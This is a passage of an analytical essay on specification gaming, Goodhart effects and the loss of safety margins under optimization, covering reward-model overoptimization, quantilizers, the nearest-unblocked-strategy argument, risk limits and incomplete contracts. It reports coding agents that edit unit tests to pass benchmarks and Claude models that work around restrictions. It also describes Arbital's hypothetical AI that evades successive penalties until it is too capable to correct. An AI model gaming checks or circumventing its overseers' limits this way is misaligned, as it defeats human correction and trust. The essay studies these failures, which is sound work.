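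Unmeasured qualities can also survive if the optimizer gives some weight to the true goal. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang prove that, in their model, an agent that responds partly to its evaluation and partly to the true goal gives unmeasured qualities too little effort, but not necessarily none.

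For example, suppose two equally important qualities each improve with the square root of the hours spent on them, and the agent has 100 hours. Ideally, each quality would get 50. If the evaluation rewards only one of them, at its true weight, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true goal, the unmeasured quality gets 20 hours. If the agent responded only to the evaluation, it would spend no hours on that quality, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A manager who remembers why the reserve exists may therefore keep part of it, but a planning program won't take that reason into account unless someone writes it into the objective. Wang and Huang add that effort spent on measured qualities can also improve unmeasured ones, which reduces the neglect but doesn't eliminate it.

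Theorem 1 also applies only to the state in which optimization ends, and Neth acknowledges that it gives no indication of how long this takes. Before then, optimizing a flawed proxy may even produce better results than optimizing the true objective. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves this for policy gradient, a training method that gradually makes a model's better-rewarded outputs more likely. Training can stall at mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. If a proxy wrongly gives those outputs a low reward, training avoids the stall and can reach excellent outputs much sooner.

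This delay offers more protection in machine learning than in planning. People often stop training a model long before it reaches an optimum. But a program that finds the exact solution to a linear plan reaches the optimum in a single run, so the theorem's long-run result may apply within an afternoon.

### What the proofs imply for buffers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model contains no uncertainty, but a buffer is valuable because of uncertain events. Applying the model to the warehouse's reserve therefore requires treating stock as something people value directly. Neth suggests treating each attribute as an expected value instead. The warehouse might then have one attribute for savings and another for the average number of orders it fills, and optimizing a proxy that counts only savings would reduce that average. But under this interpretation true utility depends only on the averages,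 and Neth notes that people may also care about how attributes vary together. Two warehouses that run out in the same week can do far more harm than two that run out a year apart, even if the averages are identical.

The warehouse example also shows that losing a buffer is different from being harmed. The plan must cover every delay on record, which requires a reserve of at least ten units, and the program cut the reserve to exactly that level, as Theorem 1 predicts. Whether the cut left the owners worse off depends on whether the Actual Balance condition holds. If the factory has a fire every ten years, the cut saves more than it costs and the condition fails, but with a fire every two years, the cut would cost an average of $9,000 a year, more than it saves, and the condition would hold. Theorem 1 gives a reserve of ten units in both cases.

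Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume, rather than prove, that the proxy always omits something people value, and their result does not require the omitted thing to be a buffer.

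## Whether more optimization power does more damage: Goodhart effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about the end state of optimization, so it doesn't establish whether each increase in optimization power along the way makes the outcome worse. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens the link between the proxy and its purpose.

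### Four ways to lose a buffer

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and each can thin a buffer.

When a proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high score also selects for favorable error. This is the *regressional* effect. Suppose the warehouse compares many suppliers, picks the one with the shortest estimated recovery time after a fire, and keeps just enough reserve stock to cover that time. The estimate is probably too short, so the reserve is probably too small.

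An *extremal* effect occurs when optimization pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the link. Perhaps the reserve has always been between 100 and 160 units, and within that range removing each unit saved a dollar a week and lost no orders. A program that extrapolates this pattern to ten units removes most of the buffer without evidence about stocks that low. The model may be too simple, or the system itself may behave differently there, as Bouchaud's supply network does below its critical stock level.

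In a *causal* effect, the intervention itself breaks the link. Suppose a company's warehouses with little stock also lose few orders, because reliable suppliers make both possible. If head office tells every warehouse to cut its stock, the suppliers won't become more reliable, and the warehouses with unreliable suppliers will lose a buffer they needed.

An *adversarial* effect requires another party with different goals. The company might pay a supplier to hold 100 emergency units, and the supplier might promise the same 100 units to four other customers. The contract still shows a full buffer, but if a storm cuts off all five customers at once and the units are split equally, each gets 20. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

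Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. The regressional case shows that a larger effect does not always mean a worse outcome.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planning program picks the plan with the highest estimated value out of 100. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000 a year. Each estimate adds an independent error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √2 × $1,000, or about $1,410. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan looks about $3,500 a year better than average. But true value and error contribute equally to the spread of the estimates, so on average each accounts for half of that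 apparent advantage, and the plan is really about $1,800 a year better than average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. When three options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the shortfall averages 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their figure for true values one unit apart, from 0.22 to 0.54.

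More search increases the disappointment, but it also finds better plans. The last column of this table changes the 100-plan example so that one plan in a thousand looks 20 units better than it should, because its estimate includes a backup supplier that has closed.

| Plans compared | Winner's estimated value | Winner's true value | True value with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
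| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A planner always gains by comparing more plans if it makes only ordinary errors in rating them, but it does best with a moderate search if it occasionally makes large ones. Suppose about one plan in 1,000 is badly flawed but rated highly. A planner that compares ten plans will seldom come across such a plan, but one that compares 10,000 will come across about ten and choose one of them.

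*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat and suggests using Bayes' rule to do it. Smith and Winkler also recommend Bayesian adjustment. In the 100-plan example with ordinary errors, the adjustment halves every estimate, so the same plan still wins, but its estimate falls from 3.5 to about 1.75.

The adjustment can change the decision when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a lean plan looks worth 3 with an error variance of 3, while a well-stocked plan looks worth 2 with an error variance of 1. If true values have a variance of 1, the first estimate shrinks to a quarter, or 0.75, and the second to a half, or 1, so the well-stocked plan is now the better choice. Lean plans may well have noisier estimates, since their value depends more on guesses about rare shortages. If so, the adjustment would restore some slack even if the managers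 searched just as hard and wanted the same things.

### When the true score rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of Goodhart effects come from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize a language model's answers against the predicted score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how far this optimization can go before the answers get worse. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

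Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-*n*, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 when *n* is 100.

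With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

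Regressional error like that in the 100-plan example can't explain the fall, because under it the true score always rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal effects. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage.

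In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended on how far the optimization went and hardly at all on the size of the language model, which complicates the idea that a stronger optimizer does more harm. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were almost equal. They tried only two sizes, however.

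These experiments used the GPT-3 series, which is now several generations old. Gao and colleagues considered those models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modify unit tests to improve their benchmark results. Agents that can do this may not follow a smooth curve.

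Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of replacing the proxy during training. If developers divide reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh feedback at each stage, the final gold score should rise by βd log *k*, assuming α and β stay the same across stages. The gain comes entirely from reducing extremal damage, and the regressional damage remains.

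### Why rare, large errors matter most

The last column of the table is a crude version of a general result. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of heavy optimization depends on how quickly the probability of a discrepancy between proxy and goal falls as the discrepancy grows (the tail of its distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful.

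Developers often try to limit the damage with a KL penalty, which reduces a model's reward the further the model strays from its original behavior. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. An optimizer can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty.

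For example, suppose a model normally produces one answer in 100,000 that contains a glitch worth 10,000 points of false reward. Raising the frequency to one in 1,000 adds about ten points to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.0036, a thousandth of the divergence from picking the best of 100 answers. The model behaves as before 99.9 percent of the time, so its true performance hardly changes. When false reward is heavy-tailed, there is always a larger and rarer glitch that adds the same average reward with an even smaller KL divergence.

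Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the damage, since optimization fails to improve true performance but doesn't make it disastrously worse. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true performance without limit if true value has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of true value.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models. Answers written by a language model received rewards that looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs that would fool the larger reward model. Using the best input they found in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The tested models therefore showed no sign of errors that defeat the penalty by giving large rewards for little KL divergence. They caution that errors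 in future reward models may have heavier tails, and that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Independence fails in the warehouse. The deepest cuts to the reserve produce both the largest visible savings and the largest hidden losses, so the error grows with the savings the program selects for. The program can never save more than $140 a week by cutting stock, so extreme glitches are not the issue there. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without assuming independence, and adds a benign category. Planners would need a result like that, because they can infer little about a buffer from light tails alone.

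### Does optimizing less restore the margin?

If optimization power causes fragility, a weaker optimizer with the same objective should keep more margin.

The economist Herbert Simon used the word satisficing for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Suppose the warehouse managers ask for any plan that saves at least $50 a week. Every reserve from 10 to 90 units qualifies. A satisficing program can keep more than 10 units but doesn't have to, so the result depends on how it searches. A program that starts at 140 and works downward stops at 90, and one that picks an acceptable reserve at random keeps 50 on average. A program that starts with the cheapest plan keeps 10, the same as if it had maximized.

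Satisficing can also fail. Kwa and colleagues consider an optimizer that picks at random among all options above a threshold. When errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the chosen option back to that of an option picked without any selection. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also argues that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer, since maximizing is an effective way to reach a threshold.

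That post introduces Jessica Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by the objective, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If some actions do hidden harm, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base distribution. That limit is ten times for the top 10 percent and a hundred times for the top 1 percent.

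Suppose managers of similar warehouses hold reserves spread evenly between 40 and 140 units. A quantilizer that picks at random from the cheapest tenth of their plans keeps about 45 units on average, while the maximizer keeps 10. If one manager in 200 would cancel the backup supplier to save the retainer, the quantilizer would do so at most 5 percent of the time, and the maximizer would always do so.

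So reducing power restores some margin, which supports the view that power contributes to fragility. But the 45-unit reserve reflects the habits of the managers who supplied the base distribution. If they had all run lean warehouses, the quantilizer would have kept a lean reserve too. Repetition also weakens the protection. If the backup supplier has a 5 percent chance of being dropped each week, it has only about a 7 percent chance of lasting the year. Taylor likewise found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

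Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee applies only if the things the objective leaves out can do limited good, though they may do unlimited harm. A cost objective that omits shortages meets this condition. If instead the harm is limited but the good is not, either copying the base distribution or maximizing outright gives a better guarantee.

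Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three tasks. But they substantially outperformed imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when they picked from the top 1 percent. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

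Early stopping is simpler. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence. Someone still has to choose when to stop, which can be hard because, as Neth points out, harm may have causes unrelated to the optimization. For example, a warehouse manager who sees orders go unfilled may not know whether the cause is thin stocks or bad weather.

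Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable amount of optimization exists under a mild condition, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They begin with the policies that would be best on average for someone with no information about the actual environment or the designer's preferences. The optimizer starts with an even spread over these policies and shifts toward those with higher proxy scores, subject to a KL penalty. A number λ sets the strength of the shift. For any limit on how much information a proxy may carry about what the designer wants, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero produce policies that beat the uninformed ones on average.

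The theorem requires some chance that these policies differ in true value, given the actual environment and preferences. If they were always equally good, shifting among them would gain nothing. Under this condition, even a badly informed objective is useful at some level of optimization power, though the gain may be tiny and the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right λ.

### What a limited optimizer gives up

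Marklund and colleagues accept the obvious objection to limiting an optimizer, which is that constraining a system also limits what it can produce. A warehouse that satisfices at 90 units pays $4,160 a year more for storage than a rival that keeps 10. The extra stock saves $16,000 worth of orders in a ten-day factory closure, so, like the original reserve, it pays for itself if closures come every two years but not if they come every ten. The satisficer keeps 90 units in both cases, because weakening the search preserves stock whether or not it is useful. An optimizer with good data on closures and an objective that counts lost orders can keep the extra stock only when it is worth the storage cost.

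Defenders of limited optimization can reply that some of the value it appears to give up never existed. Half of the apparent gain from the best of 100 plans was error, and beyond the peak of Gao and colleagues' curves, further optimization made the answers worse by the gold standard. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same bound on hidden harm does better than quantilization. Taylor also describes quantilizers that limit their impact only within a chosen domain, so a company might fully optimize delivery routes while quantilizing decisions about reserves.

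This reply is weaker when competitors and investors judge a firm by the proxy. Suppose closures happen once every three years on average, often enough for the extra stock to pay for itself. A rival that doesn't carry the extra stock still has about a 30 percent chance of going three years without a closure, and by then it has saved more than $12,000, which it can use to cut prices. The better-stocked warehouse may lose its customers before a closure makes the extra stock worthwhile.

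## Adding constraints one at a time and the nearest unblocked strategy

The warehouse managers could leave the optimizer at full strength and forbid the plans they dislike. After the fire, the obvious rule is a minimum reserve of 100 units.

Suppose the program can also choose where to keep the stock. Using invented figures, a part costs $1 a week to hold on the warehouse's shelf, $0.50 in a lock-up across the street from the supplier's factory, and $0.40 in the factory's storeroom. Parts kept off-site take a day to arrive, so the program still keeps ten on the shelf to cover a late truck.

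Under the new rule, the program puts the other 90 parts in the factory's storeroom, for a total of $46 a week. But a fire that stops deliveries also puts the storeroom out of reach, so a ten-day closure still leaves 90 orders unfilled. The managers then ban storage on the supplier's premises. The program moves the 90 parts across the street, for $55 a week, where the same fire would trap them behind a cordon. The managers then require all 100 parts to be on the warehouse's own shelf, which costs $100 a week and covers the closure. The first two rules had raised the weekly storage bill from $10 to $55 without reducing the number of orders a closure would leave unfilled.

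### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the permitted plan closest to one that designers have just forbidden. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out the argument. An optimizer rates a plan highest because of something the plan achieves. A penalty rules out that plan but leaves the reason for preferring it, so the optimizer moves to the next-best plan. That is often almost the same plan, changed just enough to escape the penalty, and it usually has the same fault.

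Arbital's example is an AI built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. The AI turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't penalized. When the programmers penalize the AI for forcing any drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After the last penalty it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it discovers a way to alter brains directly. By then it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will. Good behavior after each patch is therefore poor evidence that the patch worked, because the AI may not have found the next option yet.

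In a linear program, a new constraint that lowers the best achievable objective must bind at the new optimum. If it had any slack, the optimizer could move slightly back toward the old plan, stay within every limit and improve the objective. If a rule requires at least 100 parts, the optimal plan therefore holds exactly 100, as long as parts cost money to hold. But the new optimum may be far from the old one in other respects. The managers' third rule moved 90 parts to a different building, and the resulting plan didn't have the same fault. Arbital likewise claims only that the next plan may be very similar.

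In an early case, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organizers slowed down swapping from 1982 onward, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. Both tricks kept damaged ships from burdening the fleet. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar recent behavior in its Claude models, which often worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

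### Which planners meet the conditions

Arbital's argument applies only to an optimizer that searches for whatever serves its goal, and so replaces a blocked route with another route to the same result. Every planning program meets this condition.

The search must also cover a rich domain, with too many neighboring plans for anyone to be sure of having described all the bad ones. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because designers who want a program to avoid the center can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the center. A stock planner that chooses only the size of the reserve is just as simple, and it has no way around a minimum of 100. The planner with three storage sites was nearly as simple, which is why three rules were enough. But a planner that also selects suppliers, routes and contract terms can satisfy the wording of a rule in many ways without providing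 the intended protection.

Lastly, the designers must lack an exact test of a good outcome. People can't list all the good moves in chess, but a chess program doesn't need a list of bad moves because it has an exact definition of checkmate. A planner of buffers has no such test, because it can't score a plan against a fire that its model leaves out.

A grid dispatcher, which decides how much each power station produces, is a mixed case. The number of possible schedules is enormous, but engineers understand how power flows and can simulate a given failure under any schedule. A slightly altered version of a forbidden schedule has to pass the same simulation, so it is rejected unless the change fixes the problem. But engineers can simulate only the failures they have thought of.

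In the comments on the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that people are unlikely to build a system that maximizes a goal minus a few ad hoc penalties, because the design looks doomed. He argued that pursuing something nobody can define explicitly requires a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives would also search a rich space for a maximum. Whoever is right about advanced AI, Christiano's objection doesn't apply to planning software, which is designed to minimize a stated cost subject to a list of constraints.

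Arbital's remedy is to list the kinds of plan an AI may use instead of the kinds it may not. Managers who approve each storage site in advance can check that it would stay open during a fire. But the program can't use a better site until somebody approves it.

### Limiting how often an investor loses

A rule can fail to achieve its purpose even when the options are few and the optimizer knows all the probabilities. Banks commonly limit their value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed with no more than a given probability over a given period. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) worked out how an investor would respond to such a limit in a market where insurance is available against every outcome.

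Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fund invests $100 for a year. There is a 90 percent chance of a normal year, a 5 percent chance of a slump and a 5 percent chance of a crash. A contract that pays $1 in a normal year costs 80 cents, one that pays $1 in a slump costs 8 cents, and one that pays $1 in a crash costs 12 cents. The crash contract costs more than the slump contract, though the two events are equally likely, because money is scarcest in a crash. The fund maximizes the average logarithm of its final wealth, a common way to model caution. It therefore spends in proportion to the probabilities, $90 on the normal year and $5 on each of the others.

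Now a regulator requires that the chance of ending the year below $100 be at most 5 percent. The fund has to insure against either the slump or the crash. Raising its wealth to $100 would cost $3 for the slump and $7 for the crash, so it insures against the slump. It takes the $3 from its spending on the other two outcomes, and its wealth in a crash falls from $41.67 to $40.35.

| Rule | Normal year | Slump | Crash |
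|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $112.50 | $62.50 | $41.67 |
| Limit on how often the fund loses | $108.95 | $100.00 | $40.35 |
| Limit on expected losses | $108.95 | $80.26 | $53.51 |

The last row shows the fix that Basak and Shapiro propose, which limits the expected size of losses, with each loss weighted by the price of insuring against it. The example sets this limit so that a normal year pays as much as it does under the regulator's rule. The fund then loses money as often as a fund with no limit, but it loses less each time.

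A value-at-risk limit caps the probability that an investor's wealth ends below a set floor. Basak and Shapiro prove that when the limit binds, the investor leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability, whatever the investor's tastes or wealth. Under standard assumptions about preferences and prices, expected losses in those outcomes are at least as large as with no limit. In their calculations, the losses were only 1 to 10 percent larger than with no limit, but often two to ten times as large as under a limit on expected losses. In a falling market, an investor close to missing the floor may also hold more stocks than one with no limit, in the hope of ending above it.

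The result depends partly on how prices move. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* assumes continuous price changes. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* allows sudden jumps and finds that the jumps push the investor toward insuring every outcome, which eases the problem. But an investor who underestimates the jumps fails to stay within the limit.

In the example, the regulator's rule achieved what it literally required and halved the chance of a loss, but it did nothing to prevent the large losses that bankrupt firms, even though the fund knew the probability of a crash and the price of insurance. This supports the premise that a capable optimizer finds the margin a rule leaves open. But a better constraint on the same investor fixed the problem, as the rival view would predict.

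### Surviving the loss of any one component

Power grids rely on a rule of this kind. *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (2013) describes the N-1 criterion as requiring that no single component's failure cause a blackout.

Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, bring cheap power to a city. A dispatcher that only minimized cost might send 300 megawatts. Under the N-1 rule it can send only 200, because any two lines must be able to carry the whole load if the third fails. The rule protects 100 megawatts of slack that the dispatcher would otherwise use. But if demand for cheap power exceeds 200 megawatts, the dispatcher will send exactly 200, and if two lines fail together, the remaining line will be loaded to twice its capacity.

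Real grid codes cover some double failures. The European Union requires operators to prepare for single failures and for certain multiple failures with a common cause, such as those that bad weather makes much more likely. Simultaneous failures without a common cause count as "out-of-range", and operators don't have to include them in their tests. In the United States, *Standard TPL-001-4*, an earlier version of the planning standard, covers the loss of one component followed by the loss of another, but allows planners to cut off some customers in that case.

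Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025), from the Spanish grid operator, blames the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 on a series of events that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". Voltage rose too high and power stations disconnected in a cascade. The operator had assumed in its planning for the day that every station would help control voltage as the regulations required, and it concluded that some had not. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the stations. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulated voltage. The blackout illustrates the limits of planning for one failure at a time, but it is weak evidence about optimizers, because these findings concern voltage control rather than a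 dispatcher that cut costs too far.

### Learning the purpose behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong has proposed that a system treat patches as examples and learn what they have in common. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they keep adding colors to the ban. A better robot would work out after a few patches that it shouldn't break vases at all. Armstrong hopes that a system could eventually infer restrictions very different from any it had been given, but leaves open whether this is possible. One danger is that the system learns to manipulate the people who write the patches.

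The approach works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. In the warehouse, the bans on the storeroom and the lock-up share a purpose, to keep the reserve available when the factory isn't, and a person would probably see this at once. But a program given only addresses and prices could fit both bans with a minimum distance from the factory, and would then rent the cheapest space just beyond it. The learned rule is a proxy too, and the optimizer will also exploit its errors.

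### Fewer and broader rules

The managers could also have written a broader rule at the start, requiring the plan to fill every order through a ten-day fire at the factory that closes the surrounding street. This would block the storeroom, the lock-up and any other site that the fire cut off, without mentioning storage. Robust optimization extends the idea by requiring a plan to work across a range of cases, called an uncertainty set. But the managers' rule still covers only ten days, and nobody can list every event that such rules should cover.

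A few broad rules may nevertheless cover most of what happens. Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022), in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs*, studied a grid of 528 lines in the northwestern United States. It has 139,128 possible pairs of lines, too many for engineers to consider one by one. Only 1.5 percent of the pairs meet at a shared connection point, but these accounted for 317 (81 percent) of the 392 double outages in 14 years of records. Among triple outages, two patterns that make up about 0.05 percent of the possible triples accounted for 72 percent of those that occurred.

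This is good evidence that a short list can cover most failures, at least where they have physical causes and don't come from an optimizer searching for gaps in the rules. The list may not prevent 81 percent of the damage, though, because the other 75 double outages would remain uncovered, and a dispatcher that saves money by loading lines as heavily as the rules allow could make each of them worse.

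## Contingencies that nobody can list in advance

Every list of failures leaves out events that nobody thought of, and much of the case for premise 1 rests on that fact. Planners can be ignorant of the future in three ways. Under *risk*, they know what might happen and how likely it is, as when the warehouse managers know that factories like their supplier's burn once in ten years. Under *ambiguity*, they know that factories burn but have no reliable figure for how often. Under *unawareness*, the event has never occurred to them, as might be the case if a court froze the supplier's shipments in a dispute over who owns the part's design.

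When the probability of a risk is known, an objective can include its expected cost, for example by charging $200 for each lost order and multiplying by the probability. Under ambiguity, when the probability is uncertain, planners can test a plan against a range of probabilities. Neither method works under unawareness, when nobody has thought of the event, because the model contains nothing to assign a probability to. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for these events, but it supports the case for inevitability only if an objective has to name an event to protect against it.

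### Why contracts leave things out

Economists have argued over a similar question about contracts, which people also write in advance to govern someone else's behavior. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), a Nobel Prize lecture, describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, so the contract doesn't define purity. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The mine can then charge a high price for switching to low-ash coal, because transporting coal from anywhere else would be expensive.

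Maskin's *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002) lists three standard reasons for such gaps. A court may be unable to verify what happened, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe what could happen, or writing it all down may cost too much. Hart and Sanford Grossman argued that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. If the plant buys the mine in advance, it can order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for improvements.

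The owners could also build the plant midway between several mines and accept higher transport costs. This margin would protect them even if they didn't foresee that ash would be the problem, and it would also help if one mine flooded or went bankrupt. Hart's theory assumes the owners foresee being at the mine's mercy, even though they can't foresee what the dispute will be about.

### Forecasting losses instead of events

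Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that people who can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs don't need to describe the events that would produce those payoffs. They can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Under certain conditions, they do as well as if they had described every event in advance.

The difficulty is getting people to report their payoffs honestly, and Maskin gives a mechanism for this. In an invented example, a buyer says that a ton of coal is worth $40 to it when the true value is $60. The seller can challenge the statement. The buyer then pays a fine, and the seller offers it a choice between no trade and a ton at $50. A buyer who valued the coal at $40 would refuse, but this buyer gains $10 by accepting, which exposes the lie. A failed challenge costs the seller twice the fine,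 so the seller challenges only false statements and the buyer is better off telling the truth.

The result requires that the parties either can commit not to renegotiate or dislike risk. It also requires, roughly, that events with the same payoffs call for the same treatment. This second condition fails when an employer rewards effort it can't observe, because the event is then evidence of how hard the employee worked.

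In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Hart and Moore replied with a model that gives incompleteness a rigorous basis. Hart later admitted he was uncomfortable with its strong assumptions, such as that the parties are indifferent to risk and can always renegotiate. He still objects that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, nobody was known to have used such a mechanism. He concludes that people aren't fully rational, and Maskin concedes that they may be unable to forecast payoffs.

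The warehouse has an easier problem because its managers need a forecast but don't have to prevent another party from cheating. A ten-day stoppage costs $18,000 in lost orders whether a fire or a court order causes it. The managers can therefore estimate how often deliveries stop for ten days or more without listing the causes. This weakens premise 1 wherever many different events cause damage in the same few ways.

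### What courts and customs supply

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to the rewards that designers give AI systems. Like people who write contracts, designers can't think of everything, and they limit the effort they spend. Some goals are beyond current learning methods, much as courts can't verify some contract terms. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the reward once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to large language models.

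Yet most business runs on incomplete contracts. Suppose someone is hired to carry boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to terms that law and custom add to the written agreement. A worker who broke the vase would expect to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed. Such terms also excuse a farmer who has promised to deliver peas on Tuesday if a hurricane destroys the crop.

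Unlike a written objective, outside institutions can therefore decide after an unforeseen event what the agreement should have required, and people act differently beforehand because they expect that judgment. A stock manager might hesitate to cut a reserve from two weeks to one day for fear of looking reckless after a shortage, but that fear would not restrain a program that minimizes storage costs.

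Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to predict which actions a community would condemn and to count the predicted disapproval against those actions. They don't think designers can write the norms in directly, because norms depend on context. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. This approach protects buffers only as well as local norms do. If every warehouse in the industry keeps one day of stock, nobody will consider a one-day reserve reckless. Courts also act after the damage, when they can award a customer compensation but can't supply the missing part.

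The same paper also suggests rewarding a system partly for the broader results of its work. A program that tags photographs could be rewarded for the social network's revenue and good publicity as well as for accurate tags. Broader results reflect events that nobody listed in advance, but only after those events have happened. A planner that uses a model to forecast profit still gives no weight to whatever the model leaves out.

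In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) defends a stronger form of premise 1, on which any fixed description of human values will fail because AI systems change the world it was written for. For example, designers might define transparency as giving clear explanations, then find that a system can give clear explanations that don't reflect how it works. Spizzirri argues that updating the description doesn't solve the problem, because further changes can make each new version fail too. This argument is more persuasive for contested ideas such as transparency or consent than for physical margins, since what it means to fill every order for two weeks without a delivery is unlikely to change much.

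### Revising beliefs after a discovery

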